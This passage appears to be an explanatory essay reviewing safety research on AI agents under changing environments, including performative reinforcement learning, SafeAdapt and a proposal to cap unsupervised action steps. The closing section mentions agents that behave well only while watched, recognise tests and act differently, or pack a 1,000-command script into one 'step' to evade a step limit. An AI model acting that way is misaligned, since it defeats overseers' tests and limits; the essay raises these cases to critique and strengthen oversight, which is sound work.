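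Logs from such a robot are also misleading. They show that the earnings available from walking fall by 1% a day, but they fell because the robot was running. An engineer who extended the trend would wrongly predict that a walking robot wears out just as fast.

To correct for this, Chandak and colleagues first reweight the recorded actions to estimate how well a new policy would have done in each past period. They then reweight the data again to estimate how that policy's performance would have changed from one period to the next if the robot had been using it. In simulated tests, their method often predicted future performance much better than earlier methods did, even when the change was purely passive.

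The method assumes that the dynamics change according to a fixed rule, and that a policy's past performance is enough to predict its next performance. These assumptions may hold for motor wear, but they may fail in an office where colleagues suddenly stop checking messages after a hundred without a problem, because performance looks the same right up to the change. The old policy must also have sometimes taken the actions that the new policy tends to take, because otherwise there is no data on those actions to reweight.

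### Policies that change their own environment

In performative reinforcement learning, the dynamics depend directly on the policy in use. Each policy π has its own MDP, with transition probabilities P^π and rewards r^π. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the framework to Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023).

A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would do better in the environment that the stable policy creates. A policy is performatively optimal if it does best when each policy is judged in the environment it creates. The stable and optimal policies can differ, and this can affect safety.

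Suppose the office agent receives a reward of 1 for each message it sends directly and 0.8 for each one it passes to a colleague for review, since reviews take time. A leak reduces the reward by 10 but is recoverable. The company uses the reviewed messages to keep its email filter up to date, so if the agent sends a share q of its messages directly, each direct message leaks with probability 0.04q. Reviewed messages never leak.

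| Policy | Sent directly | Leaks per message | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always review | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Performatively optimal | 25% | 0.25% | 0.825 |
| Performatively stable | 50% | 1% | 0.80 |
| Always send directly | 100% | 4% | 0.60 |

At 50%, a direct message earns 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 on average, the same as a reviewed one, so the agent has no reason to change. But this stable policy leaks four times as often as the optimal one and earns less, because it doesn't account for how each direct message makes later ones more dangerous.

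Simple retraining doesn't even find the stable policy here. If the agent starts by sending everything for review, the filter is excellent, so retraining makes the agent send everything directly. The filter then deteriorates, and the next round of retraining makes the agent send everything for review again. Existing retraining methods avoid such cycles by adding a smoothing term to the objective and assuming that a small change in policy changes the environment only a little.

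*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first algorithm proved to reach an almost optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm tests slightly different policies and uses the resulting rewards to adjust the policy in the direction that seems best. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to changes in the policy, and the smoothing term to be strong compared with that response.

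The algorithm is unsuitable for avoiding a disaster on its own. Its proof assumes that under every policy the agent spends some minimum share of its discounted time in every state, including any unsafe ones. Its smoothing term also rewards randomness, and the algorithm looks for policies that give every action, including dangerous ones, at least a small probability. Engineers would have to block the dangerous actions separately.

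Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that what is possible when the environment can respond in any way, even abruptly, depends on the kind of stability sought. The learner draws one policy at random from a mixture for each run. The mixture is locally stable if no small change to its policies would raise the average reward. It is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture creates.

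Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can always approach local stability, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Global stability is harder to reach because the local test gives little weight to states the current policies rarely visit, and a very different policy might visit them often. In one example with two absorbing states, a mixture is perfectly locally stable, but no mixture gets closer than a fixed distance to global stability.

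If the transition probabilities can vary by at most ε between policies, the algorithm gets closer to global stability, but some error can remain forever. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee limits this error to γε/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 9,900, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the guarantee has no practical value at these settings. As the email example shows, even a perfectly stable policy can leak more than necessary.

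### Updating an agent without losing earlier safety

When the change comes from retraining, developers have more control. SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, restricts updates so that a policy proved safe on an old task stays safe on that task.

The developer first lists every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, and the safe actions in each. The method then calculates a range for each parameter of the neural network, chosen so that any combination of values within these ranges makes a safe action the most probable one in every listed state. After each training update on a new task, the method moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest value within it.

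The proof uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability is above m/(m + 1), the most probable of them must have a probability above 1/(m + 1). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(m + 1), so the agent's most probable action is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained agents on one lake, retrained them on another with holes in different places, and then tested them on the first lake again. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The averages cover ten training runs:

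| Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe runs, old lake | Success, new lake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers only the old lake, so the agent can still fall into a hole on the new one. SafeAdapt therefore protects against changes in the agent but not in the dynamics. It also requires a finite list of states, and on the largest lake, with 64 squares, the restriction slightly lowered performance on the new task.

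The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. The office agent would pass the test because it chooses the cautious action 80% of the time in Strained, above the required 50%. It would never leak if it always took its most probable action, but it chooses at random according to these probabilities, so it has a 60% risk of a leak within 100 steps. Language-model agents often choose their outputs this way, so developers would need a limit on the probability of unsafe actions.

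### Rare disasters without any change

These methods all deal with changing dynamics, but Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that rare disasters can also occur in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be. They define such an event as a state and action that people believe is impossible but that has a small probability of occurring, and whose reward people overestimate.

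Suppose insurance costs $5 and covers a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss without insurance is $10, so the insurance is worth buying. Someone who treats the 1% as zero won't buy it, and will eventually suffer a large loss even though the probability never changed.

Lee and colleagues show that misjudging probabilities needn't matter for a single decision if the options stay in the same order. But in a problem with three states and two steps, misjudged probabilities alone can change the best policy. More experience doesn't necessarily help, because if people interpret all their data through the same distorted view, their estimates converge to the distorted values instead of the true ones.

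The office agent could have such a blind spot. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance per step of leaking data directly from Normal, for example because an email program attaches the wrong file, but the engineers have declared this transition impossible. The true mean time to failure is then 100 steps instead of 110, a small error. But one leak in eleven would come from Normal, where the modeled hazard is zero, so a monitor that watched only for Strained would miss it. A robust MDP would also miss this risk if its set of possible probabilities left out that transition.

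Their main real-world example is less convincing. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008, and Lee and colleagues say that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time. But a bank depends on investors' willingness to lend to it, so their perception is arguably part of its environment. The distinction also depends on the time scale, since under the paper's definition any such event counts as arising in an unchanging environment over a short enough period. The hypothesis is still a useful warning that an engineer who has ruled out drift may have left a dangerous transition out of the model.

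### Limiting the number of unsupervised steps

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, doubts that anyone can build a good enough model. He argues that in an open-ended environment, nobody can define or observe the full state, and nobody knows which features of it would warn of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. The agent's actions are easier to observe, and its designers decide which ones are available.

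He therefore proposes to regulate sequences of actions. Designers would first exclude any action that could be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. An agent could then take T steps without supervision once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps have a very low risk. Developers would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of unsupervised steps and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. When it reached that maximum, the agent would have to stop or consult a person.

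The proposal distinguishes "acceptable" sequences, which have low risk, from "strongly acceptable" ones, which have very low risk. For the office agent, we might set these limits at 1% and 0.5%. Starting from Normal, the agent's risk over two steps is 0.3%, which is strongly acceptable, so the rule permits a third step. Its risk over three steps is 0.8%, which is acceptable but not strongly acceptable, so the rule does not permit a fourth. The rule works here even though the hazard rises at each of these steps.

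In general, one more step adds at most that step's hazard to the total risk, so the extension is acceptable if the hazard is smaller than the gap between the two limits. A gradually rising hazard stays below that gap until evidence from shorter runs rules out further extensions. Each extension needs new evidence, because showing that T steps are acceptable doesn't show that they are strongly acceptable.

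The rule fails if the risk jumps suddenly. Suppose an agent is perfectly safe for 100 steps and has a 5% chance of failure at step 101. No number of 100-step runs would reveal that risk. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave well until a certain date or until its supervisors aren't watching.

To rule out such jumps, he assumes that a sequence that has passed the test leaves the world in a state from which longer sequences can safely continue, and that no single action from such a state can cause a catastrophe. But the proposal is needed because nobody can observe the state, so the regulator cannot check the first assumption. It would be false if, for example, the first 100 steps had created the conditions for a later disaster.

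He also gives a mathematical justification, which assumes that similar sequences have similar levels of safety. In the simplest version, the distance between two sequences is the difference in their lengths. The assumption then implies that sequences of equal length are equally safe, whatever actions they contain. The argument makes more sense if it is applied only to the most dangerous sequence of each length.

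Collecting the evidence could be dangerous. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a sequence has a risk below 0.1%. Testing every length from 1 to 1,000 separately this way would take about 1.5 billion steps. If the true hazard were one in a million per step, we would expect about 1,500 failures. That many might be tolerable if each failure only misplaced a file, but not if they were the catastrophes Osogami has in mind. Testing in simulation would avoid the harm, but he notes that an agent may recognise the test and behave differently.

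The rule therefore seems better suited to recoverable harm. If the hazard jumps to 5% at step 101, an operator who permits one extra step will see a failure after about 20 runs on average and can then lower the limit. Going straight from 100 steps to 1,000 would expose each run to many more dangerous steps before the operator discovered the change.

The human check at the limit also has to restore a safe state, as well as give permission to continue. If the office agent's step counter restarts after three steps but nobody clears away its confidential text, its risk over the next three steps is 2.2%, more than twice the acceptable level. If it is in Strained at that point, the risk is 22%.

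Osogami presents the proposal as a starting point and says that its assumptions need empirical support. He acknowledges that longer sequences aren't always more dangerous, that malicious developers could evade the rule, and that he has no solution for several agents whose actions combine by chance. He also leaves open which actions should count as steps. The definition would have to be strict, because otherwise an agent could write and run a script with 1,000 commands and count it as one step.
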